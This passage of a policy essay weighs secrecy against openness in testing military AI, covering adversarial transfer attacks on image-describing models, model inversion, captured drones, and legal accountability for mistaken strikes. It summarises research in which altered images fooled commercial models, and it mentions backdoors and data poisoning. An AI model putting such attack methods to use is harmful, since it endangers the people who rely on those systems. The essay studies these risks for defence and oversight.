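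In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth argued that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks to national security of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as KJZZ quotes him. He has a good argument against the old process, because certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. A model updated every three months would be four to six versions out of date by the time it was approved, and soldiers would be using software with flaws that the supplier had already fixed. War on the Rocks, which criticises the strategy, agrees that the Pentagon should have removed many of these barriers long ago.

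Hegseth applied similar reasoning to counter-drone systems in September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Officials will give temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Temporary approval could also suit some AI. A new language model could start by summarising public documents while testers examine how it behaves with captured documents.

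Whether it is better to skip a test depends on how likely a serious flaw is. Suppose an existing model makes errors in 10 per cent of cases and a new one in 8 per cent, unless the new one has a flaw that an enemy can use to raise its error rate to 60 per cent. If p is the chance that the enemy finds and uses such a flaw, the new model's expected error rate is

8(1 − p) + 60p = 8 + 52p

This is above 10 per cent whenever p is greater than about 4 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the Pentagon should field the new model at once, and at 10 per cent it should wait. Hegseth may be right for many uses, but without testing nobody has much basis for choosing between those two figures. A short test would help only if it could find the flaw, and the usual acceptance tests would miss a backdoor. If the calculation counts every error equally, it favours speed too much, because an enemy would wait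 to exploit the flaw until errors would do the most harm.

Critics also argue that testing need not slow adoption. GAO notes that the Pentagon introduced its responsible-AI principles partly to speed up adoption, because troops are quicker to use systems they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be treated as the same thing as AI that works in operations. War on the Rocks likewise predicts that operators will bypass models whose weaknesses nobody has identified. But troops, like the West Point cadets, may follow a system more readily once they hear that it has been tested, so a hurried test could lead them to trust it more than they should.

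### Britain and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules for dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover a system from planning to disposal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system is safe and secure. Staff must follow the first part of JSP 936, which is a directive. The Pentagon's responsible-AI principles have less force. They come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who led the Government Accountability Office's review, told KJZZ that they are "not a department instruction".

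The British rules are clearer about who is accountable for a system, but most of the people who check it still work in or for the ministry. An outside researcher can read in JSP 936 what evidence a project should have, but has no right to see that evidence.

China's armed forces publish much less about how they test AI. In 2022 the Central Military Commission, which commands them, issued regulations on testing military equipment, though these are not specific to AI. They cover performance tests, trials in combat-like conditions and checks on equipment in service, all within the military's own system. A 2021 rule on flaws in network products requires manufacturers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. It also generally bars civilian researchers from publishing the details before a fix is available, and from giving unpublished flaws to any foreign organisation except the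 product's maker. If military AI includes commercial software, the Chinese state may therefore learn of flaws in that software well before other users do.

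## Does secrecy protect a vulnerable system?

Most limits on who may test defence AI exist to stop an enemy from learning how to defeat it. They work only if the enemy can't easily learn the same things another way. They can also delay repairs, because fewer people are allowed to look for flaws. Most theories of this trade-off concern ciphers and software, and they rest on different assumptions about how fast a defender can repair a flaw.

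### What the theories assume about repair

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. Two of them were that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system, and that users could easily change the key, the short secret that unlocks the messages. Kerckhoffs wanted armies to design their ciphers as if the enemy already knew how they worked, but he did not ask them to publish the designs. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the wider lesson that any secret is a potential weak point, so a system should have few secrets that are all easy to replace.

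The principle depends on repair being almost instant, as it is when an army that suspects a leak changes its key the same day. A target detector's parameters are the nearest thing it has to a key, but engineers need days or weeks to retrain a model, and a pattern that fooled the old version may well fool the new one.

Military planners have often relied on secrecy all the same. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains why with the example of a pit covered by leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones learn to walk round it. Secrecy therefore works much better against a first attack than against attackers who can try repeatedly and share what they learn. The defender can recover some of the advantage by moving the pits between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because intruders can pass it many times without discovering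 it.

Secrecy probably protects a detector on a surveillance drone better than one on an attack drone. A truck's crew never see how the surveillance drone's detector labelled them, but crews can see which trucks an attack drone hits. They can then compare painted trucks with plain ones to judge whether the paint fools the detector.

Swire developed the idea in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. The model sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side.

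| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Swire puts military cases in the bottom left because armed forces can identify their own defenders and order them to make changes without telling anyone else. This assumes that the people who can repair the flaw are inside the hierarchy, as they are when an army's own engineers trained the detector. If the detector is based on a commercial or open-weight model, the people best able to repair it may be outside, which moves the case towards information sharing.

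Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, describes a theorem he proved in 2002, according to which openness helps attackers and defenders equally. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which a large system fails is roughly

failure rate ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose K is 1 and testers have worked for 10,000 hours, so that an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a remaining flaw. If secrecy makes flaws five times harder to find for the attacker alone, the attacker needs 50,000 hours. But if the testers also worked without access, their 10,000 hours were worth only 2,000. The two effects cancel out, and the attacker again needs 10,000.

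For defence AI, the result depends on whether secrecy hampers the owner's testers as much as the enemy. Cleared testers who have the parameters keep the fivefold advantage. An army that can only query a contractor's model loses some or all of it, because its testers have about the same access as an enemy with a captured drone.

The theorem also assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson doubts the last assumption. He cites research showing that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. When he gave one company advance notice of a flaw, it spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

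Rare flaws also favour the attacker. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has already spent a million hours has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of having found that flaw. An image classifier may be similar, because so many different patterns can fool it that defending against them one at a time hardly reduces the attacker's options.

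Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explicitly include the speed of repair in their theory. Programmers can often fix ordinary software within weeks and distribute the fix over the internet. Physical and social weaknesses are harder to fix. For example, in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

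Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They were considering misuse, such as criminals faking an executive's voice on the telephone, rather than flaws in defence AI. Some detector flaws, such as missing trucks under netting, are more like software bugs, because engineers can fix them by retraining the model. A detector's general sensitivity to computed patterns is more like the master-key problem, because no known training method removes it completely.

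### Attacks built on similar models

An attacker who can't inspect the enemy's model can still use a transfer attack. Recent experiments with commercial models that describe images show that this can work well.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make such models describe a scene the attacker chose instead of the one in the picture. Their software covers parts of a picture and has an open model describe what remains. The parts that most affect the description are probably the ones worth altering. The software then adjusts the picture until it misleads a group of other open models. The altered picture stays close to the original, with a typical pixel changing by about 3 per cent of its range or less.

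The altered pictures fooled GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in up to 93 per cent of trials, although the attackers had not queried these models while preparing the pictures. When the attackers used the target itself to find the sensitive parts, the best result was 97 per cent. Both figures are best cases, so the average advantage of querying the target may be larger than four percentage points.

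*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports lower success rates of 68 per cent against Claude 3.5 and 67 per cent against GPT-4o, both older models. It counted an attack as successful if the model's description no longer matched the picture well enough, whereas Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required the model to describe the attacker's chosen scene. The gap between the figures therefore isn't a reliable measure of progress.

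An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can partly make up for this by building the attack on a second stand-in model. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested attacks on software agents that shop within a price limit, using open models as stand-ins. Attacks built on one open model worked on GPT-4o 13 or 16 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Using both together raised success to 41 per cent, and adding two more raised it only to 45 per cent.

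The same experiments also give some support to keeping a system's design secret. One attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on one image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model, but only 39 to 52 per cent of the time on three others. The paper calls these figures preliminary. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found direct transfer less effective against closed commercial models, which differ more from the attacker's stand-ins, and used several stand-ins to compensate. In *ADVEDM* (2025), which attacks models that guide robots, the success of two methods fell by about 20 and 30 per cent when the attacker had no knowledge of the target instead of partial knowledge.

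All these attacks edited image files, so an army that printed its pattern and put it on a truck would probably succeed less often. The targets were also general-purpose models trained on much the same public data as the stand-ins. A thermal or radar detector trained on military data may have less in common with any open model. The high transfer rates are therefore a stronger warning about commercial models on military networks than about specialised detectors.

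Adapting an open-weight model helps attackers, because they can download the original. According to *One Leak Away* (2025), earlier vision research found that attacks built on a pretrained model carry over better to its fine-tuned versions than attacks built on other models do. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) found that fine-tuned vision-language models can keep the flaws of their open base model, though simpler attacks rarely carried over. An army that fine-tunes a downloaded model and hides the new parameters may therefore gain little protection unless it also hides which model it started from.

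### Captured drones and leaks

The enemy may obtain any model carried on a drone. A former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) once said that his centre assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Suppose each drone lost over enemy territory has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the enemy's engineers with a readable parameter file. After 300 losses, the chance that they have at least one readable file is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Encrypting the file or wiping it after a crash lowers the chance per drone, but an army that uses thousands of drones needs that chance to be very small.

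Even if the enemy can't read the model file, they may still be able to query the model, which is enough for black-box attacks and possibly for model extraction. A model that runs only in a guarded data centre is much better protected, since the enemy would have to break in or recruit someone inside.

Even the organisations best equipped to keep a secret can lose it suddenly. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals, and most of the victims had nothing to do with the NSA.

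Competitors can also recreate a secret system independently. *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (Léveillé, 2019) gives the example of a language model that OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. By August, two recent graduates had built a similar model and put it online. Recreating a large modern model is far more expensive, but several companies now release the parameters of powerful ones.

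### What inversion and extraction recover

A captured model may also reveal information about its training images. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring this leakage before a model goes into service. The team came from Concurrent Technologies Corporation (CTC), a research company, and the US Military Academy at West Point, and included Bastian, who manages SABER.

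For each type of object a classifier recognises, the tool generates images that trigger a strong response. These images may reveal something about the training pictures. Other models then describe and classify the images, and the tool uses them to train a copy of the original classifier. The tool averages four scores, and an average below 55 per cent counts as low risk and one above 65 per cent as high risk.

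Shumaker and colleagues tested the tool on a classifier for five kinds of military vehicle: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air-defence vehicles, and two types of armoured troop carrier. In a second run, they improved the attack by tuning its image generator and description software on the classifier's training pictures.

| Measure | What a high score indicates | First run | Tuned run |
|---|---|---|---|
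| Quality loss | Another classifier recognises the generated images | 100% | 97% |
| Feature loss | Descriptions of the images reveal the names of the vehicle types | 15% | 28% |
| Label loss | Software can match the images to a list of those names | 26% | 33% |
| Model-stealing loss | The copy recognises the original's training pictures | 23% | 26% |
| Average | | 41% | 46% |

Random guessing among five types would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so most of these scores are not much better than chance. On test pictures, the copies were right 24.85 and 28.73 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for the original. Shumaker and colleagues made the copies by further training a separate classifier on generated images. That classifier had scored 69.77 per cent beforehand, so the training made it much worse, and an enemy with its own photographs of the vehicles would have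 done better without the generated images.

The quality score raises the average because, according to the paper, the method keeps only images that the original classifier labels correctly, and another classifier tends to label those correctly too. Without that score, the averages are 21 and 29 per cent. The tuned run is also a worst case, because a real attacker would not have the original classifier's training pictures.

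But a more accurate military model could leak more, so these results don't show that military models leak little. The classifier was wrong about three times in ten, and Shumaker and colleagues attribute the low leakage scores partly to its poor accuracy. A classifier of the same design that recognised ten everyday objects with about 95 per cent accuracy had an average leakage of 69 per cent, which counts as high risk. A different design trained on the same everyday pictures averaged 56 per cent, so the choice of design could also affect leakage.

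Even a partial leak could help an enemy. If it learned which vehicles a detector recognises, it might notice that its newest launcher was not among them and move that launcher more freely than the rest. CTC and West Point are building a tool that tests how easily someone could steal a defence model, according to ExecutiveBiz, but they have not announced any results.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can be worth having even if it often fails, because attackers who know less about a system usually succeed less often, as RAND's experiment with small images showed. Secrecy also means that a convoy's crew can't test paint meant to fool the detector against the real system, so they must risk their lives without knowing whether it works. Their commander may therefore keep the convoy under the trees, which slows it down even if the paint would have worked.

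Publishing a flaw can help enemies who would not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who can use a discovery but could not have made it. A paper on computing adversarial patterns mainly helps attackers with some training in machine learning, whereas a test report that a detector misses trucks covered with nets at dawn would help almost any enemy that has nets. A major power's own researchers might have discovered the same flaw, but a militia probably would not have.

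Secrecy is most valuable when repair is slow or impossible. If no one knows how to make a model resist a whole class of patterns, publishing one of them helps attackers but gives engineers little they can fix. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's argument that disclosing and fixing software flaws may do more harm than good if the flaws are independent of one another. The corrected software is hardly any safer, because so many flaws remain, and every copy that hasn't been updated becomes easy to attack.

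Armed forces also have less need than software companies to publish vulnerabilities. They can warn every unit that uses a detector and order its engineers to work on the problem, without informing the enemy.

Léveillé, a RAND researcher who had spent nearly a decade on defence AI projects, argues instead that the Pentagon should release most of its algorithms and some of its data. In 2017, 29 of the 38 entries in a well-known image-recognition contest were more than 95 per cent accurate. In a contest to fool an image classifier, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75 and 78 per cent. He infers from these results that a secret team is unlikely to do much better than the public, and that publishing its methods would therefore reveal little.

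This argument is reasonable for general methods but weaker for the flaws of a particular detector, because two models with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. Léveillé also says the risks are manageable provided the Pentagon rapidly updates its fielded systems. That is hard to do while security approval for government networks takes a year or more.

The long-term danger of secrecy is that an enemy will be the first to look for flaws. Anderson gives the example of the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. If the researchers had kept quiet, the flaws would still have been there, and a criminal who found them would have had no reason to tell the banks.

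### An illustrative model

The chance that an enemy exploits a flaw is the chance that the enemy finds it, multiplied by the chance that it is still unrepaired when the enemy is ready to use it:

P(exploited) = P(found) × P(unrepaired)

The numbers below are illustrative and based on the assumption that openness doubles the enemy's chance of finding a flaw but also brings in more people who can help repair it.

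| Case | Found | Unrepaired | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Open and repairable | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Open but hard to repair | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

With these numbers, openness is safer only for a flaw that engineers can repair quickly. The chance that the flaw is unrepaired under openness must be below 35 per cent, because 0.4 times 0.35 equals 0.14, the risk under secrecy. The comparison slightly favours secrecy, because a flaw that is hard to repair would probably also last longer in secret. But even if the chance that it is unrepaired in secret rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the risk under secrecy would be 0.18, still below the 0.24 under openness.

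Transfer attacks and captured drones could change the answer, because they help the enemy find flaws that the owner has kept secret. If the chance of finding a secret flaw rises from 20 per cent to more than about 34 per cent, secrecy becomes the worse choice even for the flaw that is hard to repair. If the chance falls below about 11 per cent, secrecy is better in both cases. A general policy on secrecy would therefore make little sense, since secrecy could be the better choice for a model in a guarded data centre and the worse choice for the same model on a cheap drone.

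Armed forces could measure most of these quantities. They could estimate how often an enemy finds a secret flaw by giving separate red teams different levels of access to a system with a known flaw and counting how many discover it. SABER's plan to vary its red team's knowledge would be a step towards this. To estimate how long flaws last, they would need to record when someone first reported each flaw, when engineers had a fix, and when the last vehicle received it. Another team would then have to attack the repaired model to check whether the fix stopped only the original pattern.

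The effect of publication is harder to measure. Analysts could check whether enemy forces start using a method soon after it is published, but the enemy may already have been working on it. Records of how many drones the enemy captures intact would help analysts estimate how long a parameter file stays secret. No armed force appears to have published such figures.

In the model, all flaws are equally harmful. In practice, a small chance that an enemy can hide a missile launcher may matter more than a large chance that it can hide a supply truck, so decision-makers would also have to weigh the damage each flaw could cause.

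### What exactly to keep secret

An army can hide a model's parameters without hiding its other properties. Hiding the parameters prevents the most precise attacks, but the protection is temporary if the model runs on drones that the enemy can capture. It is also weaker if the enemy can develop attacks using an open model that is similar enough.

An attacker who obtains the training data can learn what the model wasn't trained on, such as vehicles in snow, and where the army's cameras have been. The data is easier to protect than the model's parameters because it doesn't have to be stored on the drone. The West Point results suggest that inversion may recover little of the data from a poor classifier, but they are not evidence that the same is true of a good one.

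Detailed test results are most useful to an enemy with few technical skills, because they describe conditions in which the system fails. They become less useful once engineers repair the flaws and every unit has the new version. That is a good reason to keep a report secret for a time, but not indefinitely. However, an old report can still help an enemy if the repair was incomplete or another system has the same flaw.

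A government can reveal that a flaw exists without describing it. Everyone in the field already knows that detectors are vulnerable to adversarial patterns, so a government reveals little by admitting that its own detectors are too. But saying that a particular detector has a serious problem with camouflage would give an enemy a reason to look for the flaw. Hiding the flaw from the detector's operators also does harm, because they can't take extra care with a weakness they don't know about.

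Before a system is first used, its existence can be the most valuable secret. An enemy that doesn't know drones can choose targets without a radio link has no reason to paint its trucks to fool them. The secret is hard to keep once the system is in use, though the enemy may still not know where or how its owner intends to use it. Léveillé thinks the Pentagon should protect these intended uses more than the technical details. This seems right for widely known methods, but a detailed list of a fielded detector's failures deserves protection too.

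Swire points out that agencies have strong incentives to hide more than is good for the public, because they have no competitors who would profit from exposing their weak security.

### Why a state may keep a flaw quiet

A government that finds a flaw in a widely used product can tell the maker, which protects every user, or keep it secret and use it against rivals. Anderson wrote that the US government prefers people to report flaws in some products to the authorities first, so that police or intelligence agencies can exploit the flaws for a while.

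The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose or withhold such flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, officials from several departments consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and what intelligence the government could gain by exploiting it. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It has exceptions, including for flaws covered by agreements with foreign governments or companies.

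The US process applies to flaws that government agencies already know about. China's 2021 reporting rule requires companies to tell the state about flaws in their products, often before a fix exists. Its stated purpose is to get flaws repaired, but the state could also use the early reports against rivals that rely on the same products.

Both arrangements were designed for ordinary computer products, and it's unclear how they would apply to a pattern that fools a vision model. Such a pattern can work without any error in the code, and the maker may have no complete repair to offer. If the flaw is in a rival's purpose-built military detector, the US government has no American users to protect and a strong reason to keep the flaw secret.

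The choice is harder when both sides have adapted the same open-weight model. Suppose American engineers discover that a certain pattern hides trucks from every detector based on that model. They could secretly retrain their own detector on pictures of the pattern, while American trucks carried it to hide from the rival's detectors. A secret fix is easier here than with much commercial software, where only the maker can issue a fix and doing so alerts everyone. The advantage may not last, since the rival could also discover the pattern and compute a variant that the retrained American detector still misses. Meanwhile, allies who use the same model would remain exposed unless the United States told them, and each ally it told could leak the discovery.

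## What does secrecy do to accountability?

A government that hides a flaw from an enemy also hides it from most of the people who could ask why nobody has fixed it. Accountability requires someone to explain a decision, someone else to check the explanation, and consequences if the explanation is false or inadequate. Classification mainly makes the explanation harder to check.

### The double black box

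Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the problem a "double black box" in her book of that name and in an article for Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The outer box is the national-security establishment, which makes its decisions in secret. The inner box is the AI model, because even its programmers generally can't trace how it reaches an answer. Suppose a congressional committee wants to know why the military struck a building. If an analyst chose the building, members with access to the secret files could ask which reports persuaded the analyst. If a model ranked it first, the members might get only a score and a list of inputs.

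Deeks thinks Congress and the courts were weak checks even before AI. Congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise and are distracted by politics, and judges largely defer to the executive. After American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, for example, its owner sued, but in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case as a matter for the political branches. In April 2026 the same court refused to suspend a Pentagon ban on Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

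Deeks is more hopeful about inspectors general (the watchdogs inside government agencies), government lawyers, whistleblowers, allies and technology companies. An ally often knows which tools American forces use and can withhold its cooperation. She also wants Congress to regulate high-risk national-security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action, or at least to require regular reports. A joint committee on AI with permanent staff could supply the missing expertise, and officials from several agencies could review high-risk tools together. Her article does not discuss the press, although much of what the public knows about military AI comes from journalists.

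Most of these proposals would open the outer box, but the inner one may stay shut because the methods for explaining a complex model are approximations. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a method that trains a simple model to imitate the complex model's outputs. The simple model can be easy to understand and still misrepresent how the complex one works. An overseer may therefore learn more from error rates, including those under attack, than from an explanation of any single output.

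Marijan also distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own operators understand a system, from external transparency, where other governments or the public receive information about it. Armed forces are more willing to promise internal transparency. She thinks outside audits of military AI are unlikely, and warns that too much openness could show an enemy how to poison the data. But governments sometimes disclose very sensitive facts when it suits them. For example, some have revealed how many nuclear warheads and delivery systems they own.

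Suppliers add to the secrecy. Toh and Ayoub (2026) ask whether the Pentagon itself has the data to monitor systems that companies own. Their report, *The Business of Military AI*, was published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that also campaigns. They also say that industry leaders increasingly shape policy on buying, testing and overseeing the products they sell. The Pentagon also keeps its AI inventories secret. Unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023, whereas the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the two figures cover different things or some projects ended.

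In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who lead and coordinate the Dutch defence ministry's data-science centre, suggest contracts that let trusted government partners audit a system that stays closed to the rest of the market. These audits would help an army understand what it has bought, but they wouldn't give the public any more information about the army.

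### The case for internal accountability

Armed forces can usually name the person who gave an order and punish them. The White House based Memorandum 11 on this principle, describing an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from voters to troops. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agrees that keeping humans responsible for military AI is the right way to govern it, and sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change.

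Defenders of secrecy can also point out that cleared committees and inspectors are allowed to read reports that would be dangerous to publish. Suppose a test finds that a detector mistakes ambulances for rocket launchers at dusk. If published, the report would help a bereaved family show that the army knew of the danger. But an enemy could also learn from it how to provoke a strike on an ambulance, or why it should drive its launchers among ambulances.

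This is a strong case for keeping some details secret, but it depends on insiders doing their jobs. Nguyen and Horowitz also want Congress involved. Horowitz warns that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and says many doubt that the Trump administration does. It is also unfair to hold a commander accountable for a weakness that nobody told them about.

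The Army's "black box" memo of September 2025 is an example of internal oversight working, because the warning about flaws in the command network came while the network was still a prototype. But the public learned of the flaws only because the memo reached reporters.

Internal checks failed in Kabul on 29 August 2021, when an American drone strike killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days later General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous". The New York Times then used security-camera footage and interviews to show that Ahmadi had probably been carrying water containers, which the military had taken for explosives. A week later, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed only civilians. The Air Force's inspector general later found errors of judgement but no violation of the law, and the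 Pentagon punished nobody.

The Pentagon had already begun its own inquiry and might have reached the same conclusion without the newspaper. There is also no public evidence that AI misidentified Ahmadi's car. The case is still relevant to AI. The reporters identified the victims without secret documents, so if a detector had marked the car as a threat, they could have established that it was wrong. They could not have established why, because the model and its records would have been classified.

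### Maven's 60 per cent

The 18th Airborne Corps's figures of 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts illustrate how little outsiders can check. The figures appear to have become public through a Bloomberg article in February 2024, but the evaluations themselves do not seem to be available. The public therefore does not know the number of objects, the weather or the scoring rules behind the figures.

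Without the scoring rules, even the 60 per cent figure is ambiguous. Maven may have missed 40 of every 100 vehicles, which would leave enemy trucks unharmed, or 40 of every 100 labels may have been wrong, which would be much more dangerous for civilians.

Nor do the figures reveal how often Maven and an analyst were wrong together. If the analyst judged every object separately and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

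0.40 × 0.16 = 0.064

or 6.4 per cent of cases. If the analyst accepted every answer from Maven, the error rate would be 40 per cent. Real operators probably fall somewhere in between, depending partly on how much time they have. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven, according to War on the Rocks. Fifty officers sharing that work would have three minutes for each decision.

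Since 2024 the Pentagon has published figures on Project Maven's users, strikes and speed, but apparently none on its accuracy. The project says it can now handle 5,000 targets in a day. The Pentagon also missed its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, and War on the Rocks found no official statement on their status.

Finding out whether Maven has caught up with the analysts would not take a large study. If a tester draws n objects at random and the system identifies a share p of them correctly, the margin of error is roughly

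2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 objects and a score of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about five percentage points, easily small enough to detect whether a gap of 24 points has closed. Such a test would give Congress a current figure for ordinary conditions, though it would not measure how Maven performs against deliberate deception. The main obstacle is getting permission to use the system and suitable images.

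### Who is responsible when an enemy induces a strike?

Suppose an enemy paints a pattern on a civilian bus so that a detector labels it a rocket launcher, and an officer approves a strike that kills the passengers. The main rules governing such a strike are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain and the EU countries have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

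Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. An officer who relied on the detector alone would probably have broken the rule if they had ten minutes and a second drone available, but might not have if they had only eight seconds to stop an expected rocket attack.

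The enemy's deception doesn't release the attacker from these duties. But it counts as evidence that the mistake was honest, and if the officers took every feasible precaution, the strike may have been lawful. If they didn't, their state is responsible for the breach. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder, because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. However, a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. An officer who carelessly trusted a detector might still face punishment under national military law.

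Which precautions are feasible also depends on what the army knew. If a red team had reported that roof patterns could make buses look like launchers, planners should have required a second source before any strike on a bus-sized vehicle. But if the report was too secret for the officer to read, the officer might be blameless, and responsibility would move to whoever withheld the warning, possibly an official whose name is also secret.

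The enemy may be responsible too. The law allows ruses of war, including camouflage on military trucks. But making a bus look like a target conflicts with the enemy's duty to protect civilians under its control, and doing it to get them killed could be a crime. No court appears to have ruled on this use of adversarial patterns.

Suppliers are difficult to sue. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that concealed a bad test result could lose this protection, but the victims would first have to learn that the test existed.

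Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is meant to catch problems earlier by requiring states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Few states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews, and they rarely publish the results. A government may decide that software isn't a weapon if it only recommends targets, and so doesn't need a review. Even if lawyers review the software, engineers may retrain the model a month later. And a review that relied on tests with clean images would not show whether the system can still tell a bus from a launcher when an enemy interferes with its inputs.

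After a mistaken strike, an investigator has to ask whether an opponent caused the error and whether reasonable precautions would have caught it. Both may be true, since an attack can succeed because of negligence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Original video and the model's scores | Whether the model made the mistake | Attacking army |
| Model file and signed checksum | Whether someone replaced or altered the file | Army or supplier |
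| Training images and labelling records | Signs of poisoning | Army or supplier |
| Record of the operator's screen and actions | What the officer saw, and for how long | Attacking army |
| Earlier test reports | Whether the army knew of the weakness | Army's testers |
| The bus | Whether it carried a pattern | Usually the enemy |

With the model file and the video, the investigator could rerun the model on the same frames. They could then test two edited versions, one with the pattern removed and one with it replaced by random colours. If the model recognises the bus in both, the particular pattern probably caused the error. If the model still labels the bus as a launcher with random colours, it was fragile and an accident is more plausible. Neither result proves intent, because a company's logo could happen to have the same effect.

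Nobody can run this test if the army has overwritten the old model. An outside investigator can't run it without the army's cooperation, and the army has a reason to blame its own carelessness on the enemy. It may also want to hide a successful attack so that the enemy doesn't repeat it. In both cases, secrecy lets the army give an account that outsiders can't check.

### American, European and British rules

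Some of this evidence would exist only if a rule required officials to create and keep it. President Biden's main rules were in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024). It listed deliberate manipulation by foreign states among the risks that agencies had to monitor and reduce. The strictest requirements applied to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger national security, human rights or safety, among other things. A system that ranks targets would probably qualify.

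President Trump's Memorandum 11 rescinded those rules and their associated guidance on 5 June 2026.

| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Annual list of high-impact uses, with updates to agency heads and the national security adviser | None ordered |
| Waivers | Process for exempting high-impact uses from safeguards | Exceptions of up to a year for keeping suppliers that violate the policy |
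| Reports | Privacy, civil-liberties and safety officials report to agency heads and oversight officials | Exceptions reported to two White House advisers; other requirements left to a later policy |
| Whistleblowers | Agencies must ensure sufficient protection | Not mentioned |

Waivers under the 2024 rules let officials exempt a system from a normal safeguard, while waivers under the new rules let them keep using a company that the government would otherwise have to drop.

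*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, objects that Memorandum 11 has no equivalent of its predecessor's accompanying framework, which banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others. It also criticises the memorandum's references to the rights of "American citizens", since constitutional protections cover many non-citizens too. A more important omission for strikes abroad is that the passage on accountability deals only with censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Commanders still answer for unlawful strikes under military law, but the memorandum adds little to that duty.

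The public lost less from the rescission than officials did, because the 2024 inventory was never meant for general publication. An inspector who knew that the list existed could at least have asked for it. The requirement might return, since the later policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include an annual inventory. Memorandum 11 also orders standard testing methods, but Congress cannot learn from those methods which systems the Pentagon uses.

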